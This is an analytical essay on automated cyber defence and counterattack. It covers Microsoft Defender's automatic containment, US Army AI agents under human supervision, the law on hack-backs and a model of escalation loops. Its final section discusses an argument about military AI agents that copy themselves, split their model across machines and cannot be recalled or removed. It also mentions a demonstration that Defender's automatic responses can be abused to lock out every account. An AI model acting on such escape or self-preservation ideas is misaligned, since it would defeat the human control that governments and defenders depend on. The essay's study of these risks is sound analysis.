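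Microsoft calculates its 99 per cent precision figure from its customers' data. Before releasing a detector widely, it runs the detector in audit mode so that engineers can see what it would have flagged. These are sensible precautions, but the figure is the vendor's own and leaves out missed attacks. A detector that raised a single correct alarm a year would have a precision of 100 per cent, however many attacks it missed. The figure also reflects past activity, so it may not hold against somebody who deliberately imitates an attack.

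The evidence on speed has a similar weakness, because Microsoft chose which cases to publish and they do not show how often Defender is too late. Besides the 128 seconds at QNET, Microsoft describes an attack on a medical research lab that began at about four on a Friday morning in August 2023. Defender contained the compromised account before the intruders did any damage. In another incident, the attackers moved on to further accounts, and Defender contained those too. These cases show that automatic containment can beat human attackers at an hour when few analysts are at work.

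#### Replacing the threshold with an agent's judgement

A fixed threshold always gives the same response to the same score, so engineers can test it in advance. An AI agent can investigate before it acts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that remember earlier events, fetch more logs and extend a search from one user to related machines. An agent might discover that a strange command came from a scheduled upgrade, which a fixed rule would miss.

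The same freedom makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. Lazer and colleagues use a five-level scale on which systems that plan, act and learn continuously carry very high risk and are hard to audit. One remedy they report is to limit each agent to a single stage of the work, such as detection or recovery, so that it has fewer actions to choose from.

### When the automation cuts off the wrong people

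In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, for a virus and quarantine it automatically. Windows XP machines at companies, hospitals and universities lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. An analyst quarantining the file by hand would probably have noticed the mistake after the first machine failed.

An attacker might also cause such a failure on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes research published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warning that under certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's automatic responses to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. According to daily.dev's summary of the article, a researcher demonstrated this by simulating the signs of a serious attack, and the disabled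 accounts included those of administrators. Microsoft advised keeping the feature on and tuning it for each group of devices.

This demonstration exposes a weakness in the last of the six steps, though it does not show that criminals have used the method. A security team can undo every action only if somebody on the team can still sign in. A company could exempt an emergency account from automatic responses, but an intruder who took over that account would then be harder to stop. Microsoft generally discourages exemptions because they make the protection less effective.

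A customer's other software can also interfere with Defender. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that if Defender disables an account that an intruder is using, this program may re-enable it during the attack.

### What the US Army lets its agents do

Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up a small group called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents. By August the command had 17 agentic and cyber protection mission elements searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said then that it had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

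Eubank gave a fuller account at an army conference in October. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that each agent has the same work role as a human and that the command trains it as it would a person. Agents need a Job Qualification Readiness approval before they join supervised missions, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. The roles include data engineer and network analyst, and the task force has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents.

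*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how an agent starts in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from live systems. People check its work and retrain it, and over time they let it into the army's part of the network. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

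The practices Eubank described sound looser than approval of each action, because the teams of agents check in with the human team daily and operators review an agent's work before moving to the next task. An agent might take thousands of small steps between reviews, which would put the human on the loop for most of them. That matters little while the agents are searching logs and writing reports, but it would matter more if they could disconnect a machine.

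Eubank also said that no agent had "strayed". That suggests that the agents follow instructions, but an agent could do so and still miss an intruder or accuse an innocent user. Eubank claimed that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, but that claim doesn't address accuracy.

The command expects to loosen the present limits, and Eubank spoke of doing so step by step as the agents improve. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that in April the army had gathered technology companies to rehearse its defence against a flood of autonomous attacks, and that they discussed which processes it could eventually automate completely. Afterwards, according to Breaking Defense, the command began considering a "risk continuum" that would give agents more autonomy in some circumstances, especially in wartime.

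The army also has older tools that do not act on their own. One of them, NimbusAI, finds threats and leaves the soldier to decide how to intercept them, according to the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*.

#### Project Griffin

The army plans to respond faster through a pilot called Project Griffin. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the agents the army asked companies to build. The agents would read the army's network sensors and order defensive actions through security tools such as Microsoft Defender. They would be allowed to perform seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching weaknesses.

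Administrators would set confidence thresholds for different levels of response. They would have a record of every action, an undo function and a "master kill switch" to stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. The switch would help only if an action stayed pending long enough for someone to object, and at QNET the isolation took 12 seconds once it had started.

Wayne Sok, who manages the army's defensive cyber products, worried that adversaries could attack the agents themselves, and that many badly secured agents would therefore leave the network more exposed than before.

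Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Sok said in August that the army was still responding "at the human speed". The army had picked two vendors for the pilot by 12 October and named them late that month as AWS and World Wide Technology. Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the pilot is worth $2.6 million in total.

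### The push for machine speed

US Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million for 2026, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The budget documents call for tools that can "respond to threats faster than human operators alone can achieve".

The increase probably overstates the change in activity. The $5 million was Cyber Command's first dedicated AI funding, and the trade publication MeriTalk reports that it came out of the command's operations and maintenance budget. The command had already created an AI task force in 2024. Breaking Defense reports that the command expects its AI funding to fall to $124 million in 2028 and about $50 million a year after that.

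Much of the money would also go to work done before a decision. CDO Magazine lists mission planning, malware analysis and target development among the planned uses. Faster planning could increase the number of operations officers have to approve, which would add to the pressure to let software approve some of them.

In a speech on 24 July, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said the military must move "from human speed to machine speed" and that it would no longer be acceptable for an operator to spend hours or days working out what an alert meant (*Remarks of Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She did not specify which actions a machine should take alone, and she asked how autonomous defence could protect systems reliably without creating new risks. In April, she had told Congress that AI would automate lower-risk work and free people for specialised tasks (*Statement by Honorable Katherine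 Sutton*, 2026).

The air force's cyber commander, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, similarly said in August that AI had compressed parts of an attack into minutes and seconds and that defences had to "move just as fast" (Bennet, 2026, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*). Much of his plan consists of established measures, such as constant monitoring and dividing networks into segments.

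*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by army researchers Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, argues that agentic AI is spreading faster than the means to control it. The paper attributes this "control deficit" partly to technical weaknesses, poor governance and a lack of trust between operators and agents.

### How far is this from acting on someone else's network?

Publicly reported defensive systems that act without approval do so on their owners' machines and accounts. The US Army, however, says people still supervise all of its agents' work. Biddle reports that soldiers at keyboards have largely carried out the Army's attacks on foreign systems. ECHOTRIBBLE, which would hand some of that work to agents, is still in development. Secret programmes may be further along.

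"Disable the attacker's server" would be easy to add to a list of permitted actions, but much harder to carry out as reliably as Defender isolates a company's own laptops. Defender has sensors on the laptop it isolates, has permission to control it and can reconnect it afterwards. An organisation usually has none of these advantages on someone else's server. It would have to break in first, and would know less about who else relied on the machine. If it had identified the wrong server, it might have no way to restore what it had disabled. A precision of 99 per cent on a company's own laptops is therefore very little help in estimating how often an automatic counterattack would hit the right target.

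## When does automated defence become an attack on someone else's network?

In ordinary usage, an automated defence becomes an attack on someone else's network when it changes or disables equipment without the consent of its owner, who is often not the attacker. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, distinguishes passive defence, which works inside the defended system (as a firewall does), from active defence, which reaches beyond it. One example of active defence is a hack-back, in which a victim breaks into the machine that seems to be attacking.

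| Action | Whom it affects | Who can normally approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | The defender's users and anyone trying to reach them | The defender |
| Diverting traffic to a safe server | The same people | The defender |
| Planting decoys and tracking files | The intruder, and the owner of any machine that opens a tracking file | The defender, though the law on tracking files is less clear |
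| Seizing domains | Everyone who uses those internet addresses | A court |
| Cleaning malware off strangers' machines | The owners, who seldom know of the infection | A court, if the police do it |
| Entering an intermediary server | Its owner and its other users | A court or a government |
| Disabling the attacker's systems | The attacker and anyone else who relies on them | A government |
| Striking unrelated targets | People with no part in the attack | A government, probably at a high level |

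The ladder ranks responses by reach, but a longer reach does not always mean more harm. A large internet provider that blocks the wrong traffic could cut off a hospital, while a householder may never notice that police have deleted malware from their router.

### Responses that stay at home

A defender can do a good deal without leaving its own network. NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015), a leaked slide deck that dates from 2011, describes a system for handling attacks at the boundary of the Defense Department's networks. The system could raise an alert, block or slow the traffic, send an infected machine to a safe server instead of the attacker's, or alter a message in transit. One slide shows a command to "attack" changed to "sleep". Nobody could rewrite commands in transit by hand, so responses like these presumably follow rules that somebody approved earlier.

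A honeypot is a decoy server with nothing useful on it, so anyone who visits is probably an intruder. A tracking file is a decoy document that looks worth stealing. When the thief opens it, it contacts the defender and reveals an internet address. This is the least aggressive measure that may run the defender's code on someone else's machine, though the code only reports back.

### Seizing domains

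Malware often looks for its instructions at a particular internet domain. If a court transfers that domain to the defender, the infected machines contact the defender instead. Microsoft used this method in 2014 against two families of malware that used domains belonging to No-IP, an American company. It applied to a federal court in Nevada on 19 June and got its order a week later, before No-IP had a chance to object.

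The seizure disabled thousands of domains unrelated to the malware, as Zetter (2014) pointed out in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*. A judge had a week to consider the request, but bystanders still lost their service. The value of human approval depends on the information the person has, and all of the judge's information came from the applicant.

### Volt Typhoon's routers

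In May 2023 the United States and its allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was hiding its intrusions behind hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Malware joined the routers into a botnet, a network of infected devices under one controller's command. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* sets out how agents planned to dismantle it:

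1. They would send out one of the botnet's own commands, asking each infected router for its address and the addresses of the machines that gave it orders. A clean router could not respond.
2. They would order the malware to delete itself.
3. They would make reinfection harder, for instance by blocking traffic to and from the botnet's controllers. An owner could undo this step by restarting the router, which would also leave it open to reinfection.

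A magistrate judge in Texas approved the warrant on 6 December 2023, the same day an agent swore to the affidavit by telephone. The warrant let the FBI repeat the steps at any hour for 14 days. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* announced on 31 January 2024 that the operation had removed the malware from hundreds of routers. The FBI had asked to delay telling the owners because doing so might also have alerted the hackers.

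The warrant came 196 days after the public warning, but the judge's review cannot have taken much of that time. Investigators had to find the routers and test the commands on every infected Cisco and NetGear model they had identified. A program that needed no warrant would have saved perhaps a day, or more if it also skipped the testing.

The warrant listed the addresses of some routers and covered the rest by description, as US-based Cisco and NetGear routers that carried the malware and responded to the botnet's command. Software could then find the routers that fitted, without the judge approving each one. This was pre-delegation on a small scale. It was fairly safe because the FBI had a test that only infected routers could pass and a remedy it had already tried, neither of which defenders would have against an unfamiliar attack.

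US courts have approved several such operations since. In January 2024 the Justice Department neutralised a network of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using. In April 2026 it announced Operation Masquerade, against a different Russian campaign. Russian officers had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that some users who tried to reach services such as Microsoft Outlook were sent to fake sites that collected their passwords. With approval from a court in Pennsylvania, the FBI sent commands that restored the settings on routers in more than 23 states. The announcement does not include the date of the application, so we don't know how long approval took.

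Hackers can also fight back during a clean-up. When the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group, the hackers tried and failed to stop the operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*.

### Emotet

The Emotet takedown went a step further, because the police also took over the criminals' servers. Emotet was malware that gave its operators access to other people's computers, and they rented out that access. In January 2021 police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, seized control of the network that ran it. Dutch police put their own file on Emotet's servers, and infected computers downloaded it automatically as an update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals, and German police had built in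 a date, 25 April 2021, on which it would remove Emotet from each machine.

Dutch law requires an examining judge to authorise police hacking, and German prosecutors directed their country's part of the case. The authorities have not said how long the approvals took. German investigators had been working on Emotet since August 2018, so speed was evidently not the main concern.

Three months after the decision, the deletion ran without human involvement on computers in many countries. Not all of those countries' governments had been asked. The FBI was more cautious with Volt Typhoon. The command it used to identify infected routers worked worldwide, as a second FBI affidavit explains, but the warrant covered only routers in the United States.

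### MonsterMind

All these operations began with weeks or months of preparation. The best-known plan for an instant counterattack is MonsterMind, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that Edward Snowden described to the journalist James Bamford in *Wired* in August 2014. It would search internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack and block the attack automatically, as older programs already did. It would then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the article as quoted in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden*.

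The evidence for this is thin. Snowden said the programme was still in development when he left the NSA in 2013, and did not explain what firing back meant. It might have meant wrecking the attacking machine or only deleting the attack tools on it. Zetter wrote at the time that it was not clear "if MonsterMind even exists", and the NSA would not answer questions. Other coverage added little. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, for example, relied on the same interview.

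Electrospaces' *German journalists about working with the Snowden documents* (2016) describes a file that reached the German broadcaster NDR under the name "MONSTERMIND_presentation (copy).pptx", although the front slide was labelled CYBERCOP. The slides, dated April 2013, showed a display on which NSA analysts could watch cyberattacks around the world. NDR published three of the slides. Its documentary also described a capacity to "kill" attacks, without using the name MonsterMind, but Electrospaces could not tell whether that description came from the slides or from Snowden's memory.

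The claim that the NSA planned an automatic counterstrike therefore rests on the word of one former contractor, Edward Snowden, and the name of a file. Snowden had access to many genuine secrets, so his account deserves some weight, but no published document describes the feature or shows that anyone built it. There is better evidence that the Pentagon was interested in the general idea. Zetter points to Plan X, a five-year, $110 million programme at the Pentagon's research agency, whose aims included letting the military launch very fast attacks from preprogrammed scenarios.

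### The machine at the other end

Snowden objected to MonsterMind because attacks often pass through computers in innocent third countries. Attackers route them this way to hide, which takes little effort. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Zetter that any designer would know this, because "that's how pretty much all attacks work". Blaze still thought striking back was a problem.

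By Electrospaces' account, the CYBERCOP slides describe an Iranian attack on the US banking system that used thousands of computers around the world, controlled through servers in Germany. A program that struck back at the source of the traffic would have hit thousands of uninvolved people's computers and none in Iran. Tracing the commands back one step would only have redirected the strike to the servers in Germany, an American ally.

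Volt Typhoon's routers show the same problem from the other side. To a victim, the group's traffic seemed to come from an ordinary American address. The group also attacked organisations outside the United States, and if one of those countries had run an automatic counterstrike, it might have disabled routers in American homes. American officials would then have seen a foreign government attacking US citizens, with no sign that China was involved. (An attacker could also choose the intermediary on purpose to get somebody else blamed, but ordinary concealment is enough to cause the mistake.)

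Tracing the attack further before responding often requires the defender to see what is happening inside the intermediary. Its owner may help if asked, but that takes time. Otherwise the defender has to break in, and may find only that the trail leads to another intermediary in another country. A program that follows the trail by itself could thus intrude on several bystanders before it reaches the attacker, if it ever does.

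### The legal tests

International law has no special rules for automated responses. Schmitt, a law professor who edited the Tallinn Manual (a widely used expert guide to the law on cyber operations), argues that none are needed. If a military unit uses a program, the unit's state is responsible for what the program does, even if nobody foresaw it.

The first test is whether the response violates another state's sovereignty. Passive defence does not, because it takes effect at home. A response violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage abroad or, most experts would say, if it permanently stops equipment there from working. There is less agreement about milder effects. France regards any state cyberattack on French systems as a breach, while Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (Corn and Taylor, 2017) provides some scholarly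 support for the British position.

A state can also violate another state's sovereignty without damaging anything, by doing a job that belongs to the other government. Law enforcement is one such job, so police who clean routers in a foreign country without its consent may violate its sovereignty even if the routers work better afterwards. This may help to explain why the FBI cleaned only routers inside the United States.

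A response that would otherwise be illegal can still be lawful on one of three grounds:

- A countermeasure answers a wrongful act by another state. It must aim to stop the wrong or obtain reparation, not to punish, and it must be proportionate to the injury. The victim must normally call on the other state to stop, and give notice, before acting.
- Necessity applies when a response is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The response must not seriously impair another state's essential interests. The victim does not have to know who is behind the attack.
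- Self-defence permits force, but only against an armed attack and only as much as it takes to end that attack. No state or international organisation had publicly put a cyber operation in that class when Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, reviewed the record for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

How high an action sits on the ladder does not closely match whether it is lawful. An action on the top rung, against computers that had nothing to do with the attack, can be a lawful countermeasure if those computers are in the responsible state and the aim is to make that state stop. Disabling a hijacked server in an uninvolved country is two rungs lower, but it cannot count as a countermeasure against that country, and the defender would probably have to plead necessity.

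A state mostly bears the risk of its own mistakes. Schmitt's example is a countermeasure against one state that spills over and permanently disables equipment in another. Some experts would excuse the error if it was honest and reasonable, but Schmitt objects that this would leave the injured state with no claim to reparations. Schmitt also argues that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make that state pay.

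### Could software apply them?

Schmitt thinks automated responses can be lawful. The difficulties, which Schmitt calls "dilemmas of fact, not law", are knowing what is happening and what a response will do. An automatic hack-back could qualify as a countermeasure if the state was sufficiently certain who was responsible and could show why it had no time to give notice. If the state relied on necessity instead, the program would need very careful design.

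Stroppa is much more doubtful. Software can help identify the computer an attack came from, but to hold a state responsible, somebody has to weigh other evidence, some of which may never appear on a network. Stroppa also argues that judgements about the gravity of an attack or the proportionality of a response are qualitative and so "cannot be encoded in a computer program". That leaves retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts such as slowing an intruder down or watching one in a honeypot. Such acts require neither attribution nor a finding that anyone broke the law.

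Schmitt and Stroppa disagree partly because they address different questions. Schmitt mainly considers whether existing law can cover automated operations, and Stroppa whether current software could obey it. But they also disagree about what a victim must do before responding. States including France, the Netherlands and the United States say that a victim may skip the notice if giving it would ruin the countermeasure, and Schmitt would let an automatic response rely on this exception. Stroppa replies that even in an emergency the victim must first call on the other state to stop. On that view, an instant hack-back against a new attacker is probably illegal however good the software is.

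Stroppa's claim about encoding now looks too strong, since AI systems routinely make qualitative assessments that nobody wrote out as rules. It is unclear whether they can make these particular ones reliably, and there is hardly any record to test them on because governments seldom publish the evidence behind an attribution. Some of that evidence may also come too late for a program that must establish responsibility before it enters a network. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a legal exercise from the same centre in Tallinn, a state discovers that a suspect's soldiers were involved only after breaking into the suspect's networks without permission.

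*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, notes that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities and must ensure that it uses them lawfully.

The Volt Typhoon warrant suggests that a state could narrow the task by having officials make the legal judgements beforehand for one known campaign. They could establish which government runs it, call publicly on that government to stop, test a reversible remedy and list the machines or the signature to which it applies. The program would then only have to recognise a match. A necessity plea might work the same way for a single power station, with a rule to disable one known server that the attackers use for control if the turbines begin to fail. France would object even to this, since it holds that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case. Somebody would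 also have to keep the list up to date, because a server that the attackers rented may belong to someone unrelated a few months later.

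## How could automated systems escalate an exchange that no one chose?

A rule that lets software disable one known server produces a single response. But if the server's owner has a similar rule, the two systems can trigger each other in a loop. People who study autonomous weapons have worried about such loops for about a decade, but most were thinking of drones and missiles, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to computer networks.

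### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article and in his book *Army of None*, which has a chapter on autonomy in cyberspace. His argument starts with competition. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the Pentagon should respond if rivals let machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. A commander who distrusts such software might still switch it on for fear of losing to someone who already has.

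Nobody can test the two sides' software together beforehand, so the first full trial would take place in a real crisis. Rival militaries are unlikely to share their code, and each has a reason to make its own system hard to predict, because an enemy who can predict it can manipulate it.

Rare failures also become likely when there are enough chances for them. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) gives the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The failure rate was tiny across millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, but the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements. People were in the loop both times. One operator accepted the machine's mistaken identification, and another brought a battery to "ready" without realising that it would then fire by itself.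 They could halt the system afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry most about losing the time to check whether an alarm is real. They imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis, with software that has a split second to react to signs of an attack and could be set off by a glint of sunlight or a sudden manoeuvre. In the Cold War, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave officers time to discover that an alarm was false. Altmann and Sauer accept that such an escalation requires autonomous systems on both sides. They also quote Work as saying in 2016 that the United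 States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but would delegate in "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". The reluctance that may keep governments from building autonomous weapons was thus weaker for cyber operations from the start.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that software could cause trouble even when it works as designed. An officer can interpret a broad order, such as one to defend a border without starting a war. Software needs specific instructions, so leaders must commit to a response before they know what the crisis will look like. The other side cannot tell whether a leader intended what the software did. Horowitz and Scharre add that people would still decide how to respond to most incidents. If they are right, most automated exchanges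 would stop at the first reply.

Scharre does not expect a flash war soon. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might be several decades before combat outpaces human control. But he was describing thousands of drones along an entire front, and software can spread without anyone building hardware on that scale.

### When one step is enough

Cyber operations can also escalate a conflict without a loop. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways in which a nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that somebody was attacking its nuclear forces or the systems that control them:

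- It finds spying software and takes it for a weapon. Working out what a piece of malware can do takes time, which a crisis may not allow.
- Malware aimed at ordinary military networks spreads further than its makers intended. The United States, for one, uses some of the same communication and early-warning systems for nuclear and conventional operations.
- It blames the wrong country. In 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials found that somebody had broken into military networks and assumed it was Baghdad. The culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

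When Acton wrote, US policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems. A single automated reply that hit one of them by mistake could therefore escalate a conflict more than a long exchange of minor replies.

Acton's essay is about operations that people order, but automating them would make mistakes harder to avoid. Acton wants the president to decide personally on any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or their control systems. Software that responds within seconds could follow that rule only if it had intelligence on what each target was connected to, which Acton explains is hard to get and harder to verify.

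### A simple model of the loop

Suppose two governments run software that answers every attack it detects with a reply g times as large, where g is a fixed number called the response gain. If the first action has size A, the nth reply has size A × gⁿ.

If the gain is 0.8, each reply is 0.8 times the size of the action before it, so an attack of size 10 draws replies of 8, 6.4, and 5.12, and the exchange fades. However long it lasts, the total never exceeds A ÷ (1 − g), where A is the size of the first attack and g is the gain. Here that limit is 50, five times the first attack. If the gain is 1.2, each reply is 20% larger than the action before it, and the twentieth reply is about 38 times as large as the first attack. If each step takes ten seconds, that reply arrives after 200 seconds, and 180 steps would pass during a 30-minute meeting.

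| Response gain | Twentieth reply (first action = 1) | Total after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 181 |
| 1.05 | 2.7 | about 137,000 |
| 1.2 | 38 | about 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

No country has a quadrillion targets to attack, so something would stop the exchange long before it reached the last figure. The model is meant to illustrate how much depends on whether the gain is above or below one, not to forecast an exchange.

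The speed of the replies determines how much happens before somebody intervenes, but not whether the exchange would die out by itself. Defender's pace at QNET allows 14 replies in half an hour. If each reply were 1.2 times the size of the action before it (a gain of 1.2), the fourteenth would be about 13 times the size of the first action.

When the two sides have different gains, the product of those gains determines whether the exchange grows or dies out. Suppose one government's software replies at 1.5 times the size of the last action and the other's at 0.6 times. Each pair of replies multiplies the size by 0.9, so the exchange dies out. A restrained government can therefore stop a spiral with an aggressive one if its own gain is below one divided by the opponent's, but it must always hit back less hard than it was hit. If the restrained side struck first, the exchange would still add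 up to 25 times the first action before it faded.

Some leaders would find that hard to accept. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their drones, and then cannot back down without looking weak. The scenario is imagined, so it is not evidence, but it suggests why a government might knowingly choose a gain above one.

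A gain above one could also arise by mistake. Suppose both governments program a gain of exactly one to keep their replies proportionate, but their software overestimates the damage by 10 per cent each time. The effective gain is then 1.1, and the twentieth reply is nearly seven times the size of the first action. So requiring proportionate replies, as international law does for countermeasures, would not by itself prevent a spiral.

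A cap would stop the growth even if only one side had it. If one side's software could never reply with more than three times the force of the first action, an opponent with a gain of 1.2 would never exceed 3.6 times. Growth would end within about 80 seconds. Both sides would keep replying at that level, however, and after half an hour their actions would add up to more than 500 times the first. Ending the exchange would also require a limit on the number of replies.

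The model's crudest assumption is that neither side thinks ahead. *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models an attacker and a defender who choose each move for its expected payoff. The defender may deliberately lose a decoy system to protect something more important. An AI agent that could reason this way might decide not to reply at all, which a fixed rule cannot do, or it might decide that a larger first blow would be to its advantage.

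### What would have to be true

Two real systems would behave like the model only if all of these conditions held for both of them:

- Their replies reach the opponent.
- They have access to their targets before the exchange begins.
- The other side detects the effects and treats them as attacks.
- Nothing caps the size or number of replies.
- They do not run out of targets.

#### Reaching the opponent

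Publicly known automatic defences act only on their owners' machines, so in the model's terms they have a gain of zero. The US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents could change this if they went into service and somebody allowed them to reply without approval. Even then, a reply might hit an intermediary in a third country, and the exchange would spread to that country's government instead of returning to the original one.

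#### Access in advance

Acton notes that sophisticated malware generally has to be tailored to its target and stops working once the victim finds it and repairs the weakness. This is probably the strongest technical obstacle to rapid replies, because each reply may use up an opening that took months to prepare. AI speeds up the preparation, but in no case described so far has it been fast enough for ten-second replies. Claude needed one to four hours per weakness in the 2025 espionage campaign. At that rate, twenty replies would take between 20 hours and more than three days, which would leave people ample time to confer.

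Ten-second replies are realistic only if the software is already inside its targets, or if the attack is a crude one that needs no access, such as flooding a website with traffic. Getting inside beforehand could provoke a conflict before the software has replied to anything, since a state that discovered the intrusion in a crisis might respond with force. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines how China and the United States might react to finding such preparations, which are difficult to tell from espionage, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the risk of inadvertent escalation between the two.

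#### Detection

An automated exchange ends whenever one side fails to notice an attack. Suppose each side's software detects 90 per cent of the other's actions and has only one chance to detect each. About one exchange in eight would then reach a twentieth reply. At 50 per cent, roughly one in a million would. Many cyber weapons are built to stay hidden or to make their damage look like a malfunction, so detection may often be poor.

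Poor detection can start exchanges as well as end them. As Acton points out, a state that does not expect to notice a cyberattack may suspect one even when it has seen no sign of it, and may blame an enemy for a fault in an ageing machine.

#### No cap

Most publicly described delegations of authority have some limit, such as Defender's fixed list of actions or PPD-20's conditions for emergencies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives a reason to expect limits in general: leaders want to keep control of escalation and militaries want systems that work, so predictions of disaster often assume that governments will act against their own obvious interests.

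That argument is good for nuclear weapons, Horowitz's main subject, but weaker for cyber operations, where each action looks less dangerous and officials have been more willing to delegate. Horowitz also warns that people tend to overrate a technology early in its life and then stop looking for its errors. A military in that position might set a cap that is too high. The Cato Institute judged that cyber operations had not proved escalatory by the time it wrote, though it feared that looser rules on authorising them could change that.

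#### Enough targets

In the model, if the first attack disabled one server, the twentieth reply would disable 38, and the first twenty replies together would disable about 220. A major cyber power might conceivably have prepared access to that many. After ten minutes, though, a single reply would have to disable about 56,000 servers, and each side would also be losing the machines it needed to attack. Victims could also disconnect their networks, as Ireland's health service did in 2021. A shortage of targets would therefore prevent the model's largest totals, but it might do little to limit escalation in the first few minutes.

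### An agent that nobody can recall

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a danger that exists even if an opponent's software doesn't respond. They expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such an agent could copy itself to machines around the world and divide its model into pieces stored in several places. If defenders removed some of the pieces, the rest would replace them. A government that lost control of the agent might have no way to call it back.

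The argument holds only if such agents are feasible, states would want them, and nobody could remove them once they had spread.

Such agents look more feasible now than when Dubber and Lazar wrote. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides what to do with its access. The tools could not yet plan reliably. Agents have since planned and carried out an entire intrusion at Hugging Face by themselves. One break-in is far short of a self-repairing network across several continents, but it weakens the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to operate without supervision.

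Their account of why states would want such agents is less convincing. One motive is coercion, since threats to electricity, fuel and water are powerful. The other is what they call a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate if an enemy destroyed its government or cut the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to small states without nuclear weapons. But a dead hand deters only an enemy who knows about it, and that enemy will search for it, so the government would have to advertise the threat while hiding every means of carrying it out.

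The nuclear precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, is also less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. By most accounts, as Horowitz describes them, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and Moscow did not answer. How it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed remain disputed.

The premise about removal is the most speculative. Dubber and Lazar address the objection that large models would be easy to spot. They point to data thefts, such as the Anthem and MOVEit breaches, in which hundreds of gigabytes left networks without being detected in time. These thefts show that a model could travel unnoticed. Running it would still take powerful processors and a lot of electricity, which somebody pays for. Dubber and Lazar suggest it could run on idle clusters and neglected cryptocurrency farms, with only small loader programs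 elsewhere. This might work for a while, though the supply of powerful machines that nobody checks is presumably limited.

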